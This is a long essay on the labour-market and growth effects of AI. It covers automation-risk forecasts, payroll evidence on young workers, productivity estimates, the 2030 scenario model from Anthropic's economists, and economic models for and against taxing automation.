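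Radiology shows that a forecaster can judge a technology correctly and still be wrong about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said about ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the country has a shortage of radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign reports.

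### What happened to the flagged occupations

Three later studies compared such forecasts with employment. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021) tested the OECD's own 14 per cent estimate in 21 countries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 27 American occupations that well-known writers on automation had named as vulnerable. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) applied Frey and Osborne's scores to 70 American occupations.

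| Study | Occupations | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Riskier half | 2012–2019 | +6% |
| OECD | Safer half | 2012–2019 | +18% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 27 named as vulnerable | 2008–2018 | +7.5% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | All occupations | 2008–2018 | +6.6% |
| Broady and colleagues | High risk | 2019–2024 | −3% |
| Broady and colleagues | Medium risk | 2019–2024 | −6% |
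| Broady and colleagues | Low risk | 2019–2024 | +8% |

The OECD figures support the ranking of occupations but not the fear of mass job loss. Employment in riskier occupations grew, though more slowly than in others, and countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. Some predictions were far off. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk score but the second-fastest growth. The averages give small and large occupations equal weight, and some of the slow growth may reflect a shrinking supply of less educated workers. In 2012, 74 per cent of less educated workers had jobs in the riskier half of occupations, and over the next seven years their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points.

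The Bureau of Labor Statistics treated Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure as a forecast that total jobs would fall by that much in 20 years, which they had not claimed. Its data do contradict the popular version of the claim. Between 2008 and 2018, telemarketing jobs halved and computer programming jobs fell by 41 per cent, but both had already been shrinking quickly in the previous decade. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and jobs for customer service representatives grew by 32 per cent.

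Broady and colleagues' results look better for Frey and Osborne, but one outlier distorts them. Fashion and other models scored 0.98, yet their employment rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the high-risk average falls from −3 to about −6 per cent, the same as the medium-risk average. The scores therefore separated low-risk occupations from the others but did not distinguish medium-risk from high-risk ones. The 70 occupations came from the two ends of a ranking by usefulness of AI, so they are not a random sample. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period.

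A method can also be right about an occupation for the wrong reason. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that American retail sales employment had fallen by 25 per cent in a decade, and thought technology was the likely cause. Frey and Osborne had rated retail salespeople highly automatable, while the OECD paper stressed their contact with customers. But shops can lose staff because customers buy online, even if no machine can do a salesperson's work.

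### Exposure to language models

Language models soon did much of the writing and conversation that Frey and Osborne had thought safe for a decade or two. In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, which counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time needed for the task without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the opposite.

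Halving the time a task takes is a much lower bar than doing a whole job, so the 80 per cent and 47 per cent figures are not comparable. The new measure also did not show whether faster workers would produce more or employers would need fewer of them.

Broady and colleagues used a different measure, which Microsoft researchers had built from how people used the company's Copilot assistant. Translators, historians and writers scored near the top. Total employment in the 38 highest-scoring occupations rose by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, despite a slight dip in the final year, while it fell by about 1 per cent in the 35 lowest-scoring. Wages rose by more than a fifth in both groups.

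### Young workers and the payroll records

Totals can hide changes among people just starting work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for them in monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since generative AI spread. By November, with data to September, they put the relative fall at 16 per cent.

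Their August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, finds that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as young people's employment in less exposed ones. More experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

The 19 per cent is a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, so it does not by itself mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10 per cent, employment in exposed ones would have shrunk by 11 per cent. With growth of 25 per cent in less exposed occupations, it would have risen slightly.

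MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) sets out the main rival explanation, that firms hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had partly answered this in 2025. They controlled for shocks to each firm, so a bad year that affected all of a company's staff equally could not produce the gap. The result also held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home, and the losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

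These checks cannot rule out that firms had over-hired junior office staff in particular. But the effect of over-hiring should fade, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026. AI therefore seems likely to have caused at least part of the gap, though the payroll records do not show which employers stopped hiring because of AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found a more reassuring result in the government's household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

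Both results can be true. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the payroll count of programmers. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where people could work remotely, so causes other than AI are possible.

Evidence from France fits the payroll study better. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

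Surveys of workers are likely to miss a change of this kind, because people cannot report losing jobs that employers never advertised. In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in mid-2026, about 3 per cent, or roughly 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026)).

### The Danish study and the speed of change

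The strongest evidence of small effects comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average. The study found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

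That result is impressively precise, but it describes the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The figures for earnings and hours also follow people who already had jobs, so they cannot show whether firms were hiring fewer beginners. The Danish and American findings are therefore compatible. Victorian bootmaking shrank in the same way, because fewer young men entered the trade.

Theory also predicts a small effect when a tool saves little time, whatever the tool's eventual effect. The table applies the earlier one-industry formula, in which jobs depend on productivity and the elasticity of demand. It assumes that the tool saves everyone in the industry the same share of their time, that wages don't change, and that firms pass on the savings in lower prices.

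| Working time saved | Jobs if the elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if the elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.5% | +1.5% |
| 30% | −16% | +20% |
| 60% | −37% | +58% |

When the tools save 3 per cent of workers' time, the two industries are hard to tell apart because employment in an occupation ordinarily changes by more than that, but at 60 per cent their employment has moved in opposite directions. A near-zero effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when the tools save ten or twenty times as much time. The formula fails if machines do the whole job, because extra customers then create no work for people in that trade.

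Exposure scores go out of date as quickly as AI tools improve, because raters judge tasks against the models they know. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems on a standard coding test in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. By 2026, according to Broady and colleagues, Spotify was saying that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code and only had to review what AI had written.

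Better tools may not have large effects soon, because adoption can be slow. AT&T, for example, took decades to replace its telephone operators. For a government, the trend is more informative than any single estimate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks employment every month by age and exposure, so a government could see a fall in entry-level hiring well before it affected the national unemployment rate.

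## Estimates of how much AI adds to output

How much richer AI will make a country depends on how many tasks it could speed up, how much the country spends on those tasks, how often people use AI for them and how much it saves each time. Economists who multiply these numbers together get answers ranging from gains of less than a tenth of a per cent a year to growth faster than any in history.

### Hulten's theorem

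Most of these estimates start from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its income on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 per cent. The country can now keep the same books and have resources worth 2 per cent of its income left over to make something else. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, therefore rises by about 2 per cent. In general,

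*gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of spending affected × cost saving there*

and the gains from different tasks add up.

The formula leaves out which jobs the spare bookkeepers move to. In a competitive economy, the last worker hired adds about the same value in every trade, so moving a few people between trades makes little difference beyond the original saving. This reasoning holds only for small changes, and it assumes that prices reflect costs and that doubling every input doubles output. The formula also misses any gain from goods that do not exist yet, because it starts from what people already spend.

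### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in a paper that he first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argued that the effects would be modest. He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could affect about 20 per cent of the tasks in the American economy.
- Firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which brings the total down to 4.6 per cent.
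- AI would save about 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task.
- Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 14.4 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent, spread over ten years. Acemoglu treated even this as an upper limit, because the trials of AI had covered tasks that are easy to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discussed the first draft, which had a slightly higher figure of 0.71 per cent, or less than 0.55 per cent after allowing for harder tasks. The blog's author thought that 0.71 percentage points every year was plausible, which is ten times as much. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached almost exactly that figure, 0.7 points a year, by questioning some of Acemoglu's data, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

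Some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date for the AI systems of 2026. The 27 per cent saving is the average of two early trials, in which professionals wrote documents in 40 per cent less time and customer-service agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour. Both trials tested chatbots that predate AI agents capable of carrying out a whole assignment. The 23 per cent figure comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm has to pay for a system built for a particular visual task. An office worker can start using a language model for a new task at almost no cost, so that figure now looks low for office work.

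Acemoglu's forecast of how much people would use AI has not yet failed, however. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute run by the AI company Anthropic, estimated that in mid-2026 people were using AI in tasks that account for 14 per cent of American wages. But it estimated that they used AI in only about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, such as single contract reviews. AI was therefore involved in about 1.4 per cent of the work, compared with the 4.6 per cent that Acemoglu expected within a decade.

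Korinek and colleagues assume that AI now saves 26 to 36 per cent of the cost each time it is used. With labour at 60 per cent of national income, Hulten's formula then gives a gain so far of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. This gain, made in little more than two years, is about half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, and use of AI is still spreading. His ceiling therefore looks too low, though the 10 per cent figure is a rough judgement from surveys of firms.

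Acemoglu's estimate covers one decade and the kind of AI he could observe in 2024. In July 2026 he was one of more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter urging policymakers to put guardrails in place before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026).

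### Weak links

Hulten's formula overstates the gain from large savings when tasks depend on each other. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for that. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. In their model, total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task.

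The key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people switch towards a task that gets cheaper. Suppose it is 0.5 and there are two equally important groups of tasks. If *y₁* and *y₂* are their outputs relative to today, total output is

*Y = 1 / (½ × 1/y₁ + ½ × 1/y₂)*

Suppose AI makes the first group free, so that *y₁* is unlimited and *1/y₁* is zero. If nothing changes in the second group, *y₂* is still 1 and total output only doubles. If all the workers in the first group move to the second, *y₂* doubles and total output quadruples. The table gives output for other shares of free tasks, with initial output set to 1.

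| Share of tasks that become free | Output if inputs to the other tasks stay put | Output if the freed inputs move there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes late in automation, when few tasks still need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up greatly until machines do the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output. The two columns also show how much the gain depends on moving people between jobs, which takes time.

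The critical assumption is that the elasticity is below 1. If it is above 1, people can replace scarce tasks with plentiful ones, and making half of all tasks free would allow unlimited output. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Historical evidence gives the weak-link argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti calculated that 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had gone on automating only the tasks that machines already did in 1950. They got the list of tasks that firms automated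 in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this measurement "heroic", and the reliability of the 87 per cent estimate depends on it.

Their simulations depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. That can't literally happen, but it marks the point at which nothing in the model limits growth any longer.

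Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links, the tasks that limit total output. In Jones's fastest case, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The history of computers can't settle this, since computers left most tasks to people, and weak links slow growth only while something keeps machines from doing them.

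### Code written and software released

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier.

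AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Programmers using all three produced 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

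Demirer and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that later human effort. With that elasticity, in the earlier example of two groups of tasks, making half of the tasks free would raise output by only 26 per cent if inputs to the other half did not change. The estimate comes from stages of production in one industry, so it may not apply to the whole economy.

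People might adopt a coding tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The study checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption. A harder problem is that a line of code or a commit has no fixed value. If AI writes longer programs that do no more than shorter ones, the gain in output will seem to shrink from one stage of production to the next, even without a human bottleneck.

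The study also followed four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may lie. Even so, putting the 180 per cent into Hulten's formula would count saved changes instead of finished software.

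### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, combines Hulten's formula and weak links with a model of unemployment. The institute's parent company sells the technology in question, and the paper's measure of which tasks AI affects comes from use of Anthropic's own model, Claude. Readers can at least test the assumptions, because Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets them enter their own and see the results. The model has four parts:

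- **Production.** Output needs many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of workers.
- **Capital.** Investors supply 3 per cent more capital for each 1 per cent rise in what it earns.
- **Research.** A richer economy spends more on research, which slowly raises productivity.
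- **The labour market.** Pay in cognitive occupations falls slowly when demand drops, so firms lay people off. Those people then search for other work, and the harder it is to change occupation, the longer they take to find it.

The three scenarios differ in how far AI spreads and how disruptive it is. The upper half of the table gives assumptions and the lower half gives results at the start of 2030.

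| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
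| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario gives about the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but by 2030 instead of 2034. In every scenario GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also install more equipment. In the substantial scenario, the extra equipment adds about five of the eight points of GDP gain.

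The estimates vary widely mainly because the model multiplies three factors together. Between the modest and the extreme scenario, the share of tasks affected grows by a factor of 2.5, the share done with AI by a factor of 3, and the saving by a factor of 2.7 (measured in logarithms, as in the model). None of these differences is outlandish, but together they make the productivity gain about 20 times as large. Adoption matters as much as ability. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as expecting AI to become very capable but to enter the economy more slowly.

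The extra research contributes little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent even in the extreme scenario. But the model takes AI's progress as given, so it does not let AI speed up its own development. Korinek and colleagues say their figure for research is therefore probably a lower bound.

How workers fare also depends on how quickly cognitive pay adjusts, which nobody has measured well. In the baseline, half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 per cent, but cognitive workers would earn 42 per cent less than without AI. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, they would earn about 3 per cent more, but 24 per cent of them would be unemployed. The forecast of nearly one in five out of work therefore depends on the assumed speed of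 pay adjustment as well as on what AI can do.

### A smaller share of a larger income

In the extreme scenario the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that workers as a group need not get poorer, because their income is their share multiplied by total output, which has grown by about a third. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers together earn roughly what they would have earned without AI. Tabarrok used the model's code to extend the scenarios to ten years, and found that the modest scenario was the only one in which workers as a group would need a transfer to be as well off as without AI.

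The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario, varying how strongly capital responds to its return. Multiplying GDP by the labour share in each case gives the last row of this table.

| Extra capital for a 1% rise in its return | 1% | 3% (baseline) | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
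| Labour share | 41% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | −17% | 0% | +7% | +17% |

Simon's proof that automation raises wages assumed a constant cost of capital, the case shown in the last column. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners take more of the gain and workers lose. More capital usually arrives over ten years than over four, which favours Tabarrok's longer horizon.

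The total also does not show the large losses and gains among workers. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 per cent in the extreme scenario, while pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would offset the cognitive workers' loss. They note that no country has ever compensated people for losses from new technology on that scale.

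Tabarrok thinks this view of the adjustment is too pessimistic. The workforce can shift from accounting to nursing as accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead, and more of this can happen over ten years than by 2030. Governments could also cut taxes on wages and raise taxes on consumption, which owners of capital would partly pay. Governments have found large sums quickly before, as when American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020.

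These points make compensation look affordable, but they don't show that governments would pay it. It would also be harder to afford in some cases. Korinek and colleagues describe one in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as in the extreme one, while capital is slow to respond. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and protecting the income of cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of that gain.

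### Whether the scenarios predict anything

A model that allows growth of anything from 2.4 to 15.4 per cent is hard to prove wrong. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions. They defend the model by saying that it turns vague disagreements into disagreements about a few numbers that researchers can measure. Forecasts from banks and consultancies in 2023, for example, are close to the substantial scenario. Two people who disagree about growth can use the model to find out whether they disagree about what AI can do, how many people will use it or how much time it saves.

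The institute tested this by surveying 10,980 American adults. The median result was that GDP would be 8.6 per cent higher by 2030, again close to the substantial scenario. But about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time those tasks take.

The model is useful for organising disagreements, but only those that its inputs cover. It leaves out robots, financial crises and catastrophic risks, an omission that Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked. It also leaves out the effect of lost pay on spending. In the interwar debate, the case that displaced workers would automatically be rehired weakened once economists considered that those workers would also spend less. In the extreme scenario, 12 per cent of all workers are unemployed, and a fall in their spending could make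 matters considerably worse.

In every scenario of the model, pay outside cognitive occupations rises faster than pay within them. If AI spread widely and relative pay did not move that way, the model would be wrong, even though its authors chose no single scenario. Testing this will take time, because the scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026 and hardly differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would reveal how quickly AI is improving and spreading, though Anthropic's economists warned that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

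Early figures on how often people use AI will be more informative than GDP, because a gain of a few tenths of a per cent is hard to see in national statistics. In the extreme scenario, a government that waited for growth figures to show AI's effect on output would have less than three years before nearly one in five cognitive workers was unemployed.

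## Models used to argue for or against taxing automation

During the Great Depression, many Americans wanted the government to protect jobs by taxing the machines that replaced workers. Woirol (2018), in *The Machine Taxers*, traces the idea from conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers to federal proposals. It was popular across the country, but professional economists did not support it, and it faded quickly after 1940. By then Keynes's followers were offering another approach to unemployment, opponents kept accusing the machine taxers of being against progress, and the machine taxers had given few details of how the tax would work.

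### A proof that governments should not tax machines

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, the best tax system leaves production undistorted, which gave economists an argument against taxing machines. Suppose a robot can weld a car door for 80 and a human welder can do it for 100. A tax of 25 on the robot makes the firm choose the welder, and the country uses 20 more in resources to get the same door.

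Diamond and Mirrlees proved more than that waste is bad. Most taxes distort something, and a government might accept some waste in factories to help badly paid welders. They showed that it never needs to:

1. A household's welfare depends only on the prices it pays and the wages it takes home, after tax.
2. The government can set those prices and wages as it likes, whatever firms pay, by taxing or subsidising each good and each kind of work.
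3. If firms produce wastefully, the economy could make more from the same inputs.
4. The government can therefore slightly cut the tax on something everyone buys. Everyone is better off, and the economy meets the small extra demand by cutting waste.
5. A tax system that makes production wasteful is therefore never the best one available.

The first step fails if households receive profits, because a change in what firms pay would then reach them through dividends. The proof therefore assumes either that competition and constant returns to scale leave no pure profits, or that the government taxes them away. The second step requires a full set of taxes, such as separate rates for welders and programmers. The proof also assumes competitive markets and no side effects that prices don't reflect, such as pollution.

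If robots push down welders' pay, the theorem's remedy is to tax welders' pay less and programmers' pay more, without taxing the robots. No government has such a system. A government would have to know what work everyone does, and programmers would have a reason to call themselves welders. Later economists therefore asked what a government should do without taxes that vary by occupation.

### Taxes that stand in for missing ones

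*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, assumes that the tax office can observe what people earn but not what kind of work they do. In the model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more valuable, which widens the pay gap between them. A steeper income tax would narrow the gap but discourage better-paid people from working. A robot tax narrows the gap in pre-tax pay by raising demand for routine workers.

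In "Should Robots Be Taxed?", Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles fit a model of automation to the United States and find that the best robot tax is about 5 per cent in the first decade and falls to zero once today's routine workers have retired. The tax ends because young people can still choose other occupations, and using it to raise routine pay would discourage them from doing so.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar answer in 2023 with fewer assumptions about how robots work. Their formula for the best tax depends on how much an extra robot changes pay at each income level. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on robots in the United States, they estimated the best tax at between 1 and 4 per cent. They also showed that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

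Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo began with existing US taxes. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective tax is 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment. If a worker costs 80 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 90, tax raises the cost of the worker to about 100 and the machine to 94.50, so the firm buys the machine. The 25.5 per cent includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, which workers value as part of their pay, so it may overstate the tax bias towards machines.

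The three also assumed that too few people have jobs because labour markets work imperfectly. In their 2020 paper, they calculated that the best tax rates were about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by about 4 per cent. They saw no need for a separate tax on automation if those rates were in place, a conclusion close to Diamond and Mirrlees's. They favoured an automation tax of about 10 per cent only if the government could not change the general rates.

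### The Layoff Trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas drop the assumption that prices account for all side effects. The side effect they add is that laid-off workers stop being customers. They therefore treat cheaper production as reducing spending, whereas the interwar purchasing-power argument treated it as a source of new spending.

In the model, identical firms share one industry's customers equally, and those customers include the industry's own workers. A firm that gives a task to AI saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but the dismissed worker then spends *ℓ* less on the industry's product. With *N* firms, the firm that automated loses only *ℓ/N* of that spending, and its rivals lose the rest. It therefore gains from automating if *s* is greater than *ℓ/N*, while the industry gains only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*.

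Suppose ten firms each have one task to automate, the saving is 30 and the lost spending is 50. The table shows how one firm's profit changes.

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | 0 | −45 |
| This firm automates | +25 | −20 |

Each firm is 25 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because a firm that keeps its workers while the others automate loses 45. The same thing would happen with only two firms, since each would save 30 by automating and bear only 25 of the spending lost as a result. A monopolist would bear all 50 and keep its workers, so in this model competition makes the outcome worse.

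Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a less extreme case, in which fitting AI into the business gets harder with each task. If automating the last task costs *k* times the share *α* of tasks already automated, then

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* when firms choose separately, and *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* when they maximise their joint profit.

With a saving of 30, lost spending of 20, ten firms and a *k* of 40, each firm automates 70 per cent of its tasks, although 25 per cent would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, each firm ends up 2.80 worse off for every task it started with, whereas it would have been 1.25 better off if all the firms had automated 25 per cent.

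### Why they single out a tax on automation

The proposed remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Here it equals the spending that rivals lose, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 45 in the ten-firm example. A firm that automates would save 30, lose 5 in sales and pay 45 in tax, so it would be 20 worse off, the same loss as the industry's. In the less extreme case, the tax is 18 per task and reduces automation from 70 to 25 per cent.

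Most other policies don't change the firm's choice. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm automates, so automating still leaves the firm 25 better off. A 40 per cent tax on profits cuts the advantage to 15 but doesn't remove it. If workers own part of the firm, some of the profit comes back as spending, but much of that goes to rivals. A pact among seven of the ten firms would lead them to hold back, since together they would bear 35 of the 50. But each member would gain 25 by breaking the pact, and the others could not easily detect it.

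Retraining and income support are different, because they reduce the lost spending itself. If dismissed workers recovered all their income, a tax would have nothing to correct. Paying firms 45 for each task they leave to people would affect their choices in the same way as the tax. The claim that only an automation tax works is therefore too strong, even inside the model. The abstract reprinted by Tax Research UK, a campaigner's blog, included the word "only", but the one Ganz (2026) quoted in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* did not.

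The tax would also be far larger than the robot taxes in the earlier models. If the wage in the example is 100, the AI costs 70, so a charge of 45 is a tax of 64 per cent. With a wage of 1, the numbers behind one of Falk and Tsoukalas's charts imply a tax of 100 per cent. The case for a tax that large depends on how much layoffs actually reduce spending.

### Where the money goes

In the basic version of the model, firms' owners spend none of their gains in the industry. In *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, aiwithmike criticised this assumption, along with the assumptions of a single closed industry and identical firms. Falk and Tsoukalas had already tested the first assumption by letting owners spend part of their profits. They found that this could not remove the problem when the lost spending is larger than the saving. In the example, owners would have to spend 50 to remove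 it, but they gain only 30.

But that test leaves out the other 70, which the firm pays for the AI. The AI company passes that money on to engineers, builders, electricity suppliers and shareholders, and in the model none of them buys more from the industry as a result. That assumption is reasonable for a single industry, but then its workers can't plausibly spend half their pay on its product; call-centre staff, for example, spend almost nothing on call centres. If the industry stands for the whole economy, the workers' spending is realistic, but the 70 is also income to people in that economy.

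If the worker loses 100 and other people gain 100, total spending falls only if those people spend less of it than the worker would have. If the worker would have spent 95 and the others spend 60, spending falls by 35, or by less if their savings pay for new investment. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single industry understates the damage because layoffs also cut spending elsewhere. They are right about those losses, but a model of several industries would also have to count the new incomes.

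So far, AI seems to have added to spending. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) estimate a model in which firms must invest heavily before a new technology pays off, so demand and inflation rise first. Their main results also hold for labour-saving automation. Bank loan records fit this pattern. Since early 2023, lending commitments for investment have grown about 6 per cent more for firms in industries supplying the AI build-out than for the same banks' other borrowers, although the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more.

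Investment may not fill the gap forever, because someone must eventually buy what the machines make. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that very large-scale automation could raise investment's share of output while the consumer market shrinks, leaving AI developers with too little return.

Spending can also hold up while jobs disappear. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, notes that a typical AI data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running, while the same capital would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere in the American economy. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that data centres displace other investment, and he credits the idea to Ricardo, who described a farmer putting his wage fund into a machine. In Krugman's account, workers lose out even if total spending never falls, so his argument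 does not depend on the trap's mechanism.

### Replacing lost demand and rehiring workers

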